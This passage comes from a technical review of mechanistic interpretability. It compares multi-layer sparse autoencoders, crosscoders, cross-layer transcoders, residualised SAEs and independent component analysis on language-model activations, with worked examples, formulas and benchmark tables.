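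Most of the experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at each token and layer. They reconstructed states about as well as SAEs trained on a single layer, and training one took about as much compute as training a separate single-layer SAE for every layer.

The residual stream carries information forward, so Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. To test this, they treated the activations of latent $j$ at token $t$ as a probability distribution over layers:

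$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(t,l)}{\sum_{k} z_j(t,k)} .$$

The variance of the layer number under this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. The team computed this variance for single tokens and again after pooling a latent's tokens.

For example, suppose a latent is equally active at layers 3, 4 and 5 on half of its tokens, and at layers 9, 10 and 11 on the other half. On any one token, the variance of the layer index is 2/3. Pooling the tokens adds the variance between the two averages, 4 and 10, which is 9. The total is 9.67, and about 7% of it comes from variance within single tokens.

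In the trained SAEs, the pooled variance for a latent averaged 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents, so individual latents were active at widely different layers. But the variance within single tokens was only about 1% to 10% of a latent's pooled variance. A latent might be active at layer 4 in one text and layer 9 in another without being active at the layers in between.

The percentages alone don't prove this, since the latent in the example gives 7% even though it stays active for three layers at a time. Plots of single prompts are more direct evidence, and in those plots most latents were active at just one layer. The variance ratios also suggest that latents spread over more layers in larger models, but a count of the layers where a latent is often active did not show that increase.

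Latents may be active at only a few layers because features change direction with depth. Lawson and colleagues corrected for this drift with the tuned lens, a set of learned affine maps that translate each layer's state into its last-layer form. They applied the map before encoding and inverted it after decoding. If drift were the main cause, latents should have become active at clearly more layers.

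The evidence for this was weak. The plots showed a modest increase, and the variance within single tokens rose as a share of each latent's pooled variance. But the pooled variance fell to between 37% and 41% of the variance over all latents, and a smaller denominator raises the share even if nothing else changes. The tuned lens may also be the wrong correction. It is trained to predict the model's final output from the translated state, which puts little pressure on it to align features that matter only to the next few layers.

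The SAE itself could also make latents active across fewer layers. Only 32 latents can be active at once, so the SAE can stop representing a feature that stays in the state unchanged when later layers add stronger ones. Rescaling makes this more likely, because the feature's share of the state shrinks as the state grows. Another possible cause is that the dictionary contains near-copies of a latent for different layers. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs with very similar directions, which makes exact copies unlikely, but this check would miss copies whose directions had drifted.

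The team first tried joining the layers' vectors, so that each token had one set of latents for the whole model. They gave this up because they could not tell at which layer a latent became active. They also doubted that one set of activations could describe both an early state, which mostly encodes the word itself, and a late state, which encodes a lot of context.

### Crosscoders

Crosscoders make the choice that Lawson and colleagues rejected. A crosscoder's encoder adds up readings from all layers to give each latent a single activation, and its decoder has a separate direction for each layer:

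$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^{l}\, x_l + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_d^{l}\, z + b_d^{l} .$$

The layers thus share scores but not directions. With $d_{i,l}$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer $l$, training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert d_{i,l} \rVert_2 .$$

A latent's decoder norms, the lengths of its decoder directions, show how strongly it writes at each layer. If a latent has an activation of 2 and norms of 0, 3 and 4 at three layers, it contributes vectors of length 0, 6 and 8. Its penalty is $2 \times (3 + 4) = 14$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Taking the norm of all three directions joined into one long vector would give $2 \times 5 = 10$, the same as for a latent that writes at only one layer with a norm of 5. Summing the norms therefore penalizes a latent more for spreading across layers. It also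 makes the loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs.

Lindsey and colleagues, in work they describe as preliminary, trained a crosscoder on the states after every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. At the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one of its latents can describe what separate SAEs have to learn again at each layer. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model at a given error. But every crosscoder latent has weights at all 18 layers, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

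Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers did not help. The loss changed almost linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size gave a particularly good tradeoff.

Most latents had their largest norm at one layer and smaller norms before and after it. The decline was sudden for some and gradual for many, and quite a few had substantial norms at most layers. Their directions were far more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even between layers where the norms stayed large. This is evidence against a single set of directions for all layers, at least for states. A gradual rise in the norm could mean that several layers each compute part of a feature, or that one layer computes it and the next amplifies it.

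A crosscoder also imposes more persistence than the norms suggest. Because a latent has only one activation per token, its relative strength at each layer is the same in every text. If a feature appears at layer 3 in one text and at layer 9 in another, a crosscoder either needs two latents or represents both cases imprecisely with one. Results from the multi-layer SAEs suggest that such cases are common, although limits on the number of active latents could have exaggerated their frequency.

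One variant comes close to decomposing a layer update. Its encoder reads only the state entering an MLP, while its decoder reconstructs both that state and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: some wrote almost entirely to the incoming state, some almost entirely to the MLP's output, and the rest to both.

The latents specific to the MLP's output may be features that the MLP has just computed. One responds to words for uniqueness, such as *special* and *exceptional*, and its strongest inputs are latents for particular words of this kind. For latents that wrote to both the MLP's input and its output, the two directions were only weakly related on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features without nonlinear changes but in a different direction, which could explain the drift between layers. An ICA component of the updates could therefore have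 the same scores as a component of the incoming state and still write in a new direction.

Researchers also use decoder norms to compare models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to follow features across training checkpoints instead of layers. In a comparison of two models, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents with a large norm in only one model tend to be active often and on unrelated inputs. This makes them hard to interpret, even though they appear to be features that only one model has.

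### How many layers does a latent use?

The decoder norms show where a latent writes but not where it reads. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both. Their coherence score has the form

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l S_{i,l}}{\max_l S_{i,l}} ,$$

which runs from 1, if everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, if all count equally. For norm coherence, $S_{i,l}$ is the decoder norm. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when zeros replace the input from layer $l$. A latent that loses all its activation without layer 5, half without layer 4, half without layer 6 and none without any other layer has a functional coherence of 2. If it writes equally strongly to eight layers, its norm coherence is 8.

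Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the states at eight middle layers of four models. In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was about 2. They conclude that crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span layers.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. If a feature stays in the state through all eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it by reading one layer and doesn't need to read the other seven. The feature's functional coherence would then be 1, even though it persists. Low functional coherence shows that the crosscoder doesn't combine evidence from many layers, which would be a failure mainly for features that several layers build together.

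Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of common factors, so the weights at different layers are no longer independent. It can also hide each layer from the encoder with 5% probability, while still requiring the decoder to reconstruct every layer. A latent that relies on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence roughly doubled with both changes, but not with the change to the weights alone.

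The table gives the average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, here out of 100) on six sparse probing tasks.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, no layers hidden | fmxcoder, 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

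Ordinary crosscoders did much worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, a serious weakness for a method that takes more compute to train. The best scores came from the fmxcoder with no hidden layers, whose functional coherence was no higher than a crosscoder's in Pythia-410M. The gains in probing therefore seem to come from building the weights from common factors, and making latents depend on more layers reduced those gains.

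Hiding layers may still help interpretation. In the version trained on Gemma with 5% hidden, latents with high functional coherence responded to US states and cities or to words for regret and failure, while those with the lowest coherence responded to digits and closing brackets. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classed 3,319 latents in that version as semantic, compared with 405 in the ordinary crosscoder, but Demou and colleagues warn that it is not always reliable at this distinction. They trained each version only once per model and did not try attention or MLP outputs.

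### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder does describe MLP outputs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $z_l$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $l$, the predicted MLP output at layer $k$ is

$$\hat{m}_k = \sum_{l \le k} D_{l \to k}\, z_l + b_k .$$

A latent that reads at layer 3 might add $(1, 0)$ to the MLP output of layer 3 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ to that of layer 6, per unit of activation. Its score is the same at every layer from its reading layer onwards, but its direction can differ at each one. The architecture links the layers, since the latent's addition at layer 6 depends only on what it read at layer 3, but training can make the later decoder vectors arbitrarily small. An 18-layer model needs 171 decoders, one for each pair of reading layer $l$ and output layer $k$ with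 $l \le k$, whereas separate transcoders would need only 18.

*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder and traces how latents influence one another on a given prompt. With separate SAEs at each layer, a feature that persists across layers would be represented again at every layer, with each copy linked to the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, a late latent can connect directly to the early one that produced its input, which makes the graph of these influences much shorter.

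The replacement's measured faithfulness depends on the test. One can replace a single MLP, replace all of them while giving each encoder the original model's states, or replace all of them and let errors build up. Braun and colleagues, who compared transcoders with their decomposition of a model's weights, note that a perfectly faithful replacement would score about the same on all three tests. Their method outperformed cross-layer transcoders as well as ordinary ones, with the same caveat about training objectives.

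In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image model stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but deteriorated when they replaced every layer at every token. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders behaved very similarly, so the main benefit of the extra decoders was clearer links between layers rather than much better fidelity. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* reports recovering 82–89% of the original performance of ESM2, a model of protein sequences. These percentages do not carry over to language models, because the tasks and baselines differ.

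A cross-layer transcoder can also match the MLP outputs exactly while misrepresenting the mechanism. Suppose the MLP of layer 1 detects a combination of two features and writes $a$, and the MLP of layer 2 reads $a$ and writes $b$. A faithful description has one latent at each layer. But the transcoder can use a single latent at layer 1 that writes $a$ to the first output and $b$ to the second, and a sparsity penalty will usually favour this version because it has only one active latent. If an experimenter removes $a$ between the layers, the real model no longer produces $b$, but the transcoder still predicts it.

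*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a Boolean toy model and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A note published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that ordinary transcoders can also diverge from the real mechanism, even when the model only has to compute absolute values.

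The choice of transcoder also affects experiments that change a model's behaviour. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used several open cross-layer transcoders to steer models towards a different word as they wrote verse. The highest ratio of the word's new probability to its old one varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and it varied with the transcoder rather than the model. With transcoders from one developer, the ratio was between $10^5$ and $10^7$ and the word's probability reached 0.48 to 0.85. With the finished transcoders from another, the ratio was at most 157 and the probability never exceeded 0.000005. Even a ratio of 33,860 left the word with a probability of only 0.009, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of whether steering worked. A failure to steer may mean that the transcoder is poor, even if the model uses the feature.

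### Pairing separate dictionaries

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match separately trained SAEs using SAE Match. This method compares only the SAEs' weights, so it does not require running the model on text. It can also compare SAEs trained from different random seeds.

The method looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the paired weights. Before comparing the weights, it adjusts for the activation thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs, which tend to grow with depth as the norms of the states increase. This adjustment, called folding, multiplies each latent's decoder direction by its threshold and divides its encoder weights by the same number. Folding sets every threshold to 1 without changing the SAE's output.

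Folding can change which latents are paired. Suppose layer A has latents with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ and thresholds 2 and 10, while layer B has the same directions with thresholds 10 and 2. Without folding, latents with equal decoder directions are paired at an error of 0. After folding, the directions are $(2, 0)$ and $(8, 6)$ at layer A and $(10, 0)$ and $(1.6, 1.2)$ at layer B. Pairing the latents whose original directions were equal now gives an error of 128, while the opposite pairing gives 41.6. Folding therefore helps only if a latent's threshold helps identify which feature it represents.

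Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across the public SAEs for the states of Gemma 2 2B and used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. Folded matching got better ratings than unfolded matching, and pairs with smaller errors tended to have more similar descriptions. From layer 10 onwards, similarity declined gradually with distance between layers but remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, hardly any pairs had the same meaning.

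The early failures may be due more to the SAEs than to Gemma. The public SAE at layer 2 averages 141 active latents per token and the one at layer 3 averages 59, so many latents at layer 2 may have no counterpart at layer 3. Matched latents predicted the next state better when the SAEs had more similar numbers of active latents.

That prediction test skips a layer by encoding the state before it, relabelling the latents according to the pairing, and decoding with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10, this raised the model's loss only slightly, but decoding with the earlier layer's own SAE did at least as well. Most of the success therefore comes from the similarity between neighbouring states, and the test gives little evidence that the pairs are right.

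SAE Match does not share directions or scores across layers during training. It can measure whether features persist, but it pairs them one to one, and Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not fit such a pairing.

### Training on what an earlier layer cannot predict

Separate SAEs spend many of their latents on information that an earlier layer already contained. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, therefore remove what an earlier state can predict before they train the later SAE. For two selected layers, they fit an affine map from the earlier state to the later one and keep the remainder:

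$$r_{l'} = h_{l'} - (A h_l + c).$$

The later SAE learns to reconstruct $r_{l'}$. One recovers the whole state by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the later SAE's output.

This remainder resembles a layer update, but it is not the same. If the two layers are neighbours, $h_{l'} = h_l + u_{l'}$, and so

$$r_{l'} = u_{l'} - \big[(A - I)h_l + c\big] .$$

The remainder equals the update only if $A$ is the identity and $c$ is zero. Otherwise, it is the update minus the part that an affine function of the earlier state can predict. Suppose a layer always removes 90% of a finance feature and adds an independent signal with mean zero along a second direction. On a token with 10 units of finance and a new signal of 3, the update is $(-9, 3)$. The fitted affine map keeps 10% of finance, so the remainder is $(0, 3)$. ICA on updates could find the deletion, whereas a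 residualised SAE leaves it in the matrix $A$, where no latent describes it.

Poduval and colleagues also used layers that are further apart. In Pythia-1.4B, they took the states at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, so each remainder combines the additions of six layers. They fitted the maps on 500,000 tokens. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, with between 40 and 320 active latents per layer ($k$).

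Residualised SAEs reconstructed the original states less accurately than ordinary SAEs, with an explained variance of 0.780 to 0.864 against 0.823 to 0.902. However, their directions overlapped less, and they gave a lower cross entropy at every value of $k$ when reconstructions from clean states replaced all four layers. At $k = 320$, their cross entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

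The comparison may favour the residualised SAEs, because a state contains the entire running sum. If the reconstructions replace the states at every position, the replacement at layer 18 overwrites the effects of the three earlier ones, so the loss depends only on the layer 18 reconstruction. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from 320 active latents, while a residualised SAE also uses latents from the three earlier layers, up to 1,280 in total. A fairer test would compare an ordinary SAE at $k = 320$ with residualised ones at $k = 80$.

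When each SAE instead received states that earlier replacements had altered, ordinary SAEs did better at small $k$, and the residualised ones overtook them only at $k = 160$. With few latents, an SAE may miss much of the remainder, and the affine maps cannot restore what it missed. In Gemma 2 9B, which the team tested only at $k = 160$, the residualised SAEs did better at every spacing between layers, raising the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs.

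In tests of individual features, the better type of SAE depended on the task. With $k = 40$ in Pythia, classifiers using the five best latents were 87.9% accurate with residualised SAEs and 84.9% accurate with ordinary ones, but the gap almost vanished at $k = 320$. TPP results also mostly favoured residualised SAEs. In all eight comparisons on Pythia, ordinary SAEs were better at removing a misleading attribute without damaging the real task. At $k = 80$, they scored 0.045 against 0.002 when the same total number of latents was removed from both.

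Residualised SAEs have separate directions and scores at each layer. The affine map measures how much of a state carries forward linearly, and training excludes that part from the later dictionary. Poduval and colleagues note that the remainder could also be the target for other kinds of SAE. It could be a target for ICA too. Unlike a raw update, the remainder from a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the earlier state, apart from the effects of regularisation and sampling. A component of the remainder therefore cannot be just a linear copy of something in the earlier state, although it may still depend on that state nonlinearly.

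## How independent components compare with sparse autoencoder features

ICA performed worse than sparse dictionaries in the first comparisons on language models, and for almost three years researchers used it mainly as a baseline. Liu and Han's 2026 benchmarks were more favourable to ICA. However, the early ICA fits may have been poor, and the later benchmarks also have problems.

### The 2023 baselines

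Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the main early comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the preprint of the study that linked kurtosis to interpretability scores. They used Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a width of 512. They compared 150 features from an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions against 150 each from the coordinate axes, random directions, principal components and ICA.

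GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation at every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA at layer 4 and had hardly any advantage in the final layer. ICA was the best of the four alternatives, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to its search for non-Gaussian directions. They also compared how precisely they could edit the model's behaviour using SAE latents and principal components, but they did not include ICA in this test.

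ICA had done worse in preliminary tests that summer, when its directions for the neuron activations inside an MLP of the same model were no easier to interpret than single neurons. But that fit used only about 65,000 activation vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Even in pure Gaussian noise, a direction aimed at one such vector would have an excess kurtosis of about 65, so ICA could easily have picked out chance patterns in the sample. The published study used about a million vectors for MLPs and four million for the residual stream, for which the same calculation gives 4.2 and 0.07. A shortage of data therefore can't explain ICA's lower scores on residual stream states.

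The scoring method is a more plausible source of distortion, though it did not necessarily lower ICA's scores. If a feature alternates between 4 and 6 throughout its five top fragments and is zero in the random ones, a description that predicts 5 everywhere in the top fragments and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.96, even though it explains none of the variation within a fragment. The method therefore favours directions that stay active over long stretches of text. When the team scored features on random fragments alone, all the scores fell, but the SAE kept its lead, especially in the early layers.

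The handling of signs may also have affected the results. The team set negative activations to zero for random directions and coordinate axes, but describes no such step for ICA components, whose signs are arbitrary. If it picked the top fragments by highest positive score, the description of any component with its long tail on the negative side would have been based on the wrong examples.

Liu and Han object to how the 2023 baseline was fitted. It used a standard FastICA implementation from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library, and their convergence tests on GPT-2 Small suggest that such fits are unreliable on language models. However, they did not repeat the Pythia comparison, and a layer can fail the strict convergence rule because of only a few components.

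The objection therefore weakens the 2023 result but doesn't reverse it. A poorly converged fit would probably have lowered ICA's scores, so the true gap may be smaller than the published one. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, although refitting six layers of width 512 and scoring both methods again would take little compute.

### Predicting concepts from a few components

For their own comparison, Liu and Han ran two SAEBench tests, sparse probing and TPP, on states from layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 12 and 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Neither these results nor the 2023 fits to MLPs concern layer updates, because the 2023 fits used the activations of neurons inside the MLP, before the output matrix turns them into an update.

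SAE latents are never negative, so the team split each ICA score $s_i$ into two features:

$$f_i^+ = \max(s_i, 0), \qquad f_i^- = \max(-s_i, 0).$$

Splitting each component into a positive and a negative side turns a score of −3 into 0 on the positive side and 3 on the negative side. Sparse probing averages each feature over all the tokens of a text before selecting the best $k$, so without the split, positive and negative scores can cancel. If half the tokens score 3 and half score −3, the signed average is zero, but each side averages 1.5. The split also doubles the number of features available to a classifier, to 1,536 for a full basis in GPT-2 Small.

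Averaged over eight datasets, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models. It consistently beat principal components and ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from stored activation vectors instead of training one.

The comparison with principal components is the most informative about ICA's objective, because a full set of principal components and a full ICA basis fitted to the same data are two coordinate systems for the same vectors. Before components are split by sign, a linear classifier that could use every coordinate would do equally well with either. ICA's advantage at small $k$ therefore suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better criterion than variance for finding useful directions.

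The public SAEs have many more features than ICA, so the team also tried smaller dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma. They used Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries let the first latents reconstruct activations without the rest. These smaller dictionaries scored below ICA, but an SAE designed for that size might score higher than one cut from a larger dictionary.

A score described as "competitive" also needs to be compared with that of an untrained baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have as many active latents as a trained one. Classifiers using five latents were 74.4% accurate with the random SAE and 85.8% accurate with the trained one. A method can therefore score well above 50% without having learned anything about the model's features.

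Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent wrote along another latent's direction. The SAE's probing accuracy stayed at 85.7%, because the test uses only the latents' activations. Automated interpretability scores didn't change either. ICA's probing results likewise support its reading map but don't test its writing map.

### Removing a few components

TPP uses the writing map because it sets the $N$ features most relevant to a class to zero and then reconstructs the state. Liu and Han recombined the two sides of each ICA score before reconstructing. In all three models, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched or exceeded it when $N$ was large.

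They attribute the pattern at large $N$ to dictionary size. Removing 500 ICA sides eliminates a third of the 1,536 in GPT-2 Small, while removing 500 latents eliminates only 1.5% of an SAE with 32,768. The same reasoning makes ICA's lead at small $N$ harder to interpret, because ten ICA sides may carry far more of a state than ten narrow latents.

Suppose that removing ten ICA sides lowers the target classifier's accuracy by 0.30 and the others' by 0.05, while for ten SAE latents the corresponding drops are 0.05 and 0.005. Subtracting the unintended effect from the intended one gives ICA a score of 0.25 and the SAE 0.045. But the SAE is more selective, because its intended effect is ten times its unintended one, compared with six times for ICA. Liu and Han also plot the two effects separately, and ICA's unintended effect stays comparatively small at low $N$. Comparing the intended effects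 at equal unintended effects would be fairer still.

The benchmark's scores also vary with the random seed, which is a deeper problem. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the seed. The table gives the average scores and the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with ten latents, that difference comes from applying Chanin's formula to the reported spread.

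| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

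With ten latents removed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP score is larger than the score itself. With at least 50 removed, TPP was flawed in a different way, because the score fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The rank correlation between an SAE's TPP score and how closely its directions matched the true ones was −0.03 with ten latents removed and 0.60 with 500 removed. But the scores correlated even more strongly with SAE quality when the classes depended on rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn, so TPP seems to measure something other than how well an SAE recovers features.

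A related test, on which ordinary SAEs beat residualised ones, removes a misleading attribute, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Of the 35 trained SAEs, 11 scored higher on it than a perfect dictionary containing the true features. The audit recommends against using either benchmark. Sparse probing agreed much better with the ground truth, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, which makes good dictionaries hard to tell apart.

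ICA's lead on TPP probably isn't due to noise alone, since it appeared in three models after averaging over layers and datasets. TPP is also sensitive to gross failures, as its score fell from 0.046 to 0.004 in the experiment with the shuffled decoder. The lead is reasonable evidence that analysts can remove a few ICA components and affect mainly the intended class, but poor evidence that ICA components are closer than SAE latents to the features the model uses. The artificial activations would allow a direct test of this, but the audit covers only SAEs.

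### Do the two methods find the same directions?

Liu and Han compared each component's writing direction with every decoder direction of the public SAE at the same layer and kept the highest absolute cosine. Most components had a moderate match. They picked the components with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model from the randomly sampled components that people had labelled. The last column shows whether the matching latent was active at the component's strongest example, and where it ranked among the active latents.

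| Model and layer | Component's label | Cosine with nearest latent | Rank of that latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | Water, Removed | 0.10 | Inactive |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | After | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 71 in No. | 0.09 | Inactive |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Accusation of bad behaviour | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | Female-centred narrative | 0.73 | 3 |
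| Qwen 3.5 2B Base, layer 1 | Certain name | 0.08 | Inactive |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base, layer 18 | Study protocol | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base, layer 22 | Either/or, whether/or | 0.68 | 3 |

Each component is matched to the closest of thousands of sparse autoencoder features, so even a random direction would have a best cosine above zero. That cosine would be about 0.15 against 32,768 random directions in GPT-2 Small, and about 0.09 against 16,384 in Gemma. The lowest matches in these two models are no better than chance, but the median matches are well above it.

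A low cosine doesn't show that the SAE has missed the concept. The latent nearest to the "Water, Removed" component is inactive at the component's strongest example, but another latent could activate on the word *water* while writing in a different direction. A component could also combine several latents. An equal sum of four orthogonal decoder directions has a cosine of 0.5 with each, and an equal sum of 100 has a cosine of 0.1 with each. Comparing activations on the same tokens, or rebuilding each component from a few latents, would distinguish these cases from ones where the SAE has missed the concept.

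Some of the closer matches raised doubts about the SAE labels. Neuronpedia labelled the latent nearest to the "Female-centred narrative" component as positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han measured an activation of 99.5 for this latent on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel and beauty. Changing the woman to a man lowered the activation to 77.0, and then changing his interests to cars, football and video games lowered it to 40.75. Neuronpedia's label seems wrong, but "Female-centred narrative" may be incomplete as a replacement, since changing the interests had a larger effect than changing the gender.

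ICA components and SAE latents also differ in how their activations vary along a text. In the sentence about Maya's errand at the bank, most of the strongest SAE latents peaked at a single token or a short span, while several ICA components stayed active across the financial words. Liu and Han suggest that ICA tends to capture context and SAEs more local events.

Part of this difference may come from the SAE's activation function. Suppose a direction's raw readings at five tokens are 1, 2, 8, 2 and 1. An encoder that subtracts 3 and sets negative values to zero turns them into 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, although the raw readings vary smoothly. Applying a similar threshold to the ICA scores would show how much of the difference remains.

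### Size and cost

ICA's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer parameters. A full reading map for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has $2{,}304^2$ entries, or 5.3 million, and the writing map can be computed from it. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million weights in its encoder and decoder, 14 times as many.

The difference in fitting compute is much larger. Each FastICA iteration on $n$ vectors takes roughly $4nd^2$ arithmetic operations, so 50 iterations on a million Gemma states take about $10^{15}$. Training an SAE takes roughly six operations per weight and token. With 75 million weights and 4 billion tokens, the low end for Gemma Scope, training takes $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about 1,700 times as many as ICA. If ICA needed 300 iterations to converge, SAE training would still take nearly 300 times as many operations. These estimates leave out the compute for running the language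 model, which also grows with the number of tokens.

Much of the gap comes from the amount of data, and Liu and Han don't compare the methods on equal amounts. Anyone who downloads a public SAE also doesn't have to train it. ICA's low compute requirement therefore matters most for models, layers or updates that have no public SAE, and for analysts who want to refit the components on specialised text.

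Someone reading a full ICA decomposition of a Gemma state has 2,304 scores to consider, almost none of them exactly zero, whereas an SAE might give the state about 100 active latents. The table for the word *bank* shows only the three strongest components, so it leaves out nearly all the scores.

### Exact but not sparse

A full ICA basis reconstructs its input exactly. If the fit used row normalisation, the analyst must also store each state's original length, one extra number per token. A reduced basis loses everything outside the directions it keeps.

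One could get a sparse description from a full basis by keeping only $k$ components. The error is the sum of the discarded contributions, $\sum_{i \notin K} s_i D_i$, where $K$ is the set of components kept. When choosing which to keep, the ranking should at least take into account the length of each component's writing direction as well as its score. For example, a component with a score of 6 and a direction of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.6, while one with a score of 2 and a direction of length 3 contributes a vector of length 6.

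High kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a few scores are enough. The table shows the share of the total squared score that the 64 largest of 768 independent scores would retain for four invented distributions with unit variance.

| Distribution of each score | Excess kurtosis | Share retained by the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 39% |
| Laplace, with density proportional to $e^{-\alpha\lvert s\rvert}$ | 3 | 55% |
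| Half the variance from rare spikes, half from a Gaussian background | 24 | 68% |
| Zero on 95% of tokens | 17 | Almost 100% |

In the third row, each component has a spike on 1% of tokens. The 64 largest scores capture the spikes but miss most of the background, so they leave out almost a third of the total, even though this distribution has higher kurtosis than the one in the last row. ICA's heavy-tailed components could easily have such a background. The shares are in whitened units, which give every direction equal weight. In the original activations, a few directions can have much more variance than the rest, so the loss there could be larger or smaller.

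Nobody seems to have measured this loss for ICA on a language model. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made a related comparison on vectors that summarise satellite images. On one set of 64-dimensional vectors, 16 ICA components explained 69.6% of the variance, while SAEs with about 16 active latents explained 93.4% to 97.3%. However, ICA had to use the same 16 components for every vector, while the SAEs could choose different latents from 1,024 each time. The ICA reconstruction was identical to that of the first 16 principal components because both span the same space. An autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed fixed during training still explained 77.5%, so some of the SAEs' advantage comes from having more directions to choose from. Keeping each vector's largest scores in a full ICA basis would allow a similar choice, but from only 64 components.

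The missing test would be easy to run with the public ICA fits. One could keep the $k$ largest contributions at each token, put the reconstructed state back into the model, and compare the increase in loss with the increase from an SAE at the same $k$.

SAEs are sparse, but their reconstruction errors can matter a great deal. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the states at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with SAE reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means its cross-entropy loss (the log of perplexity) rose by 0.47. Later SAEs do better, but none of those compared here is exact. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, points out that editing latents cannot change the part of a state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. That part could be, for example, a vector 45% as long as the state.

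Unlike an SAE, a full ICA basis reconstructs the state without error, but it doesn't necessarily explain more. Some of what an SAE leaves out may end up in ICA components that are nearly Gaussian or that nobody can label. A fair comparison would measure how much of the state the labelled ICA components reconstruct and how much the labelled SAE latents reconstruct.

### More features than dimensions

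The main theoretical objection to ICA is still superposition, which would leave some features without a component of their own.

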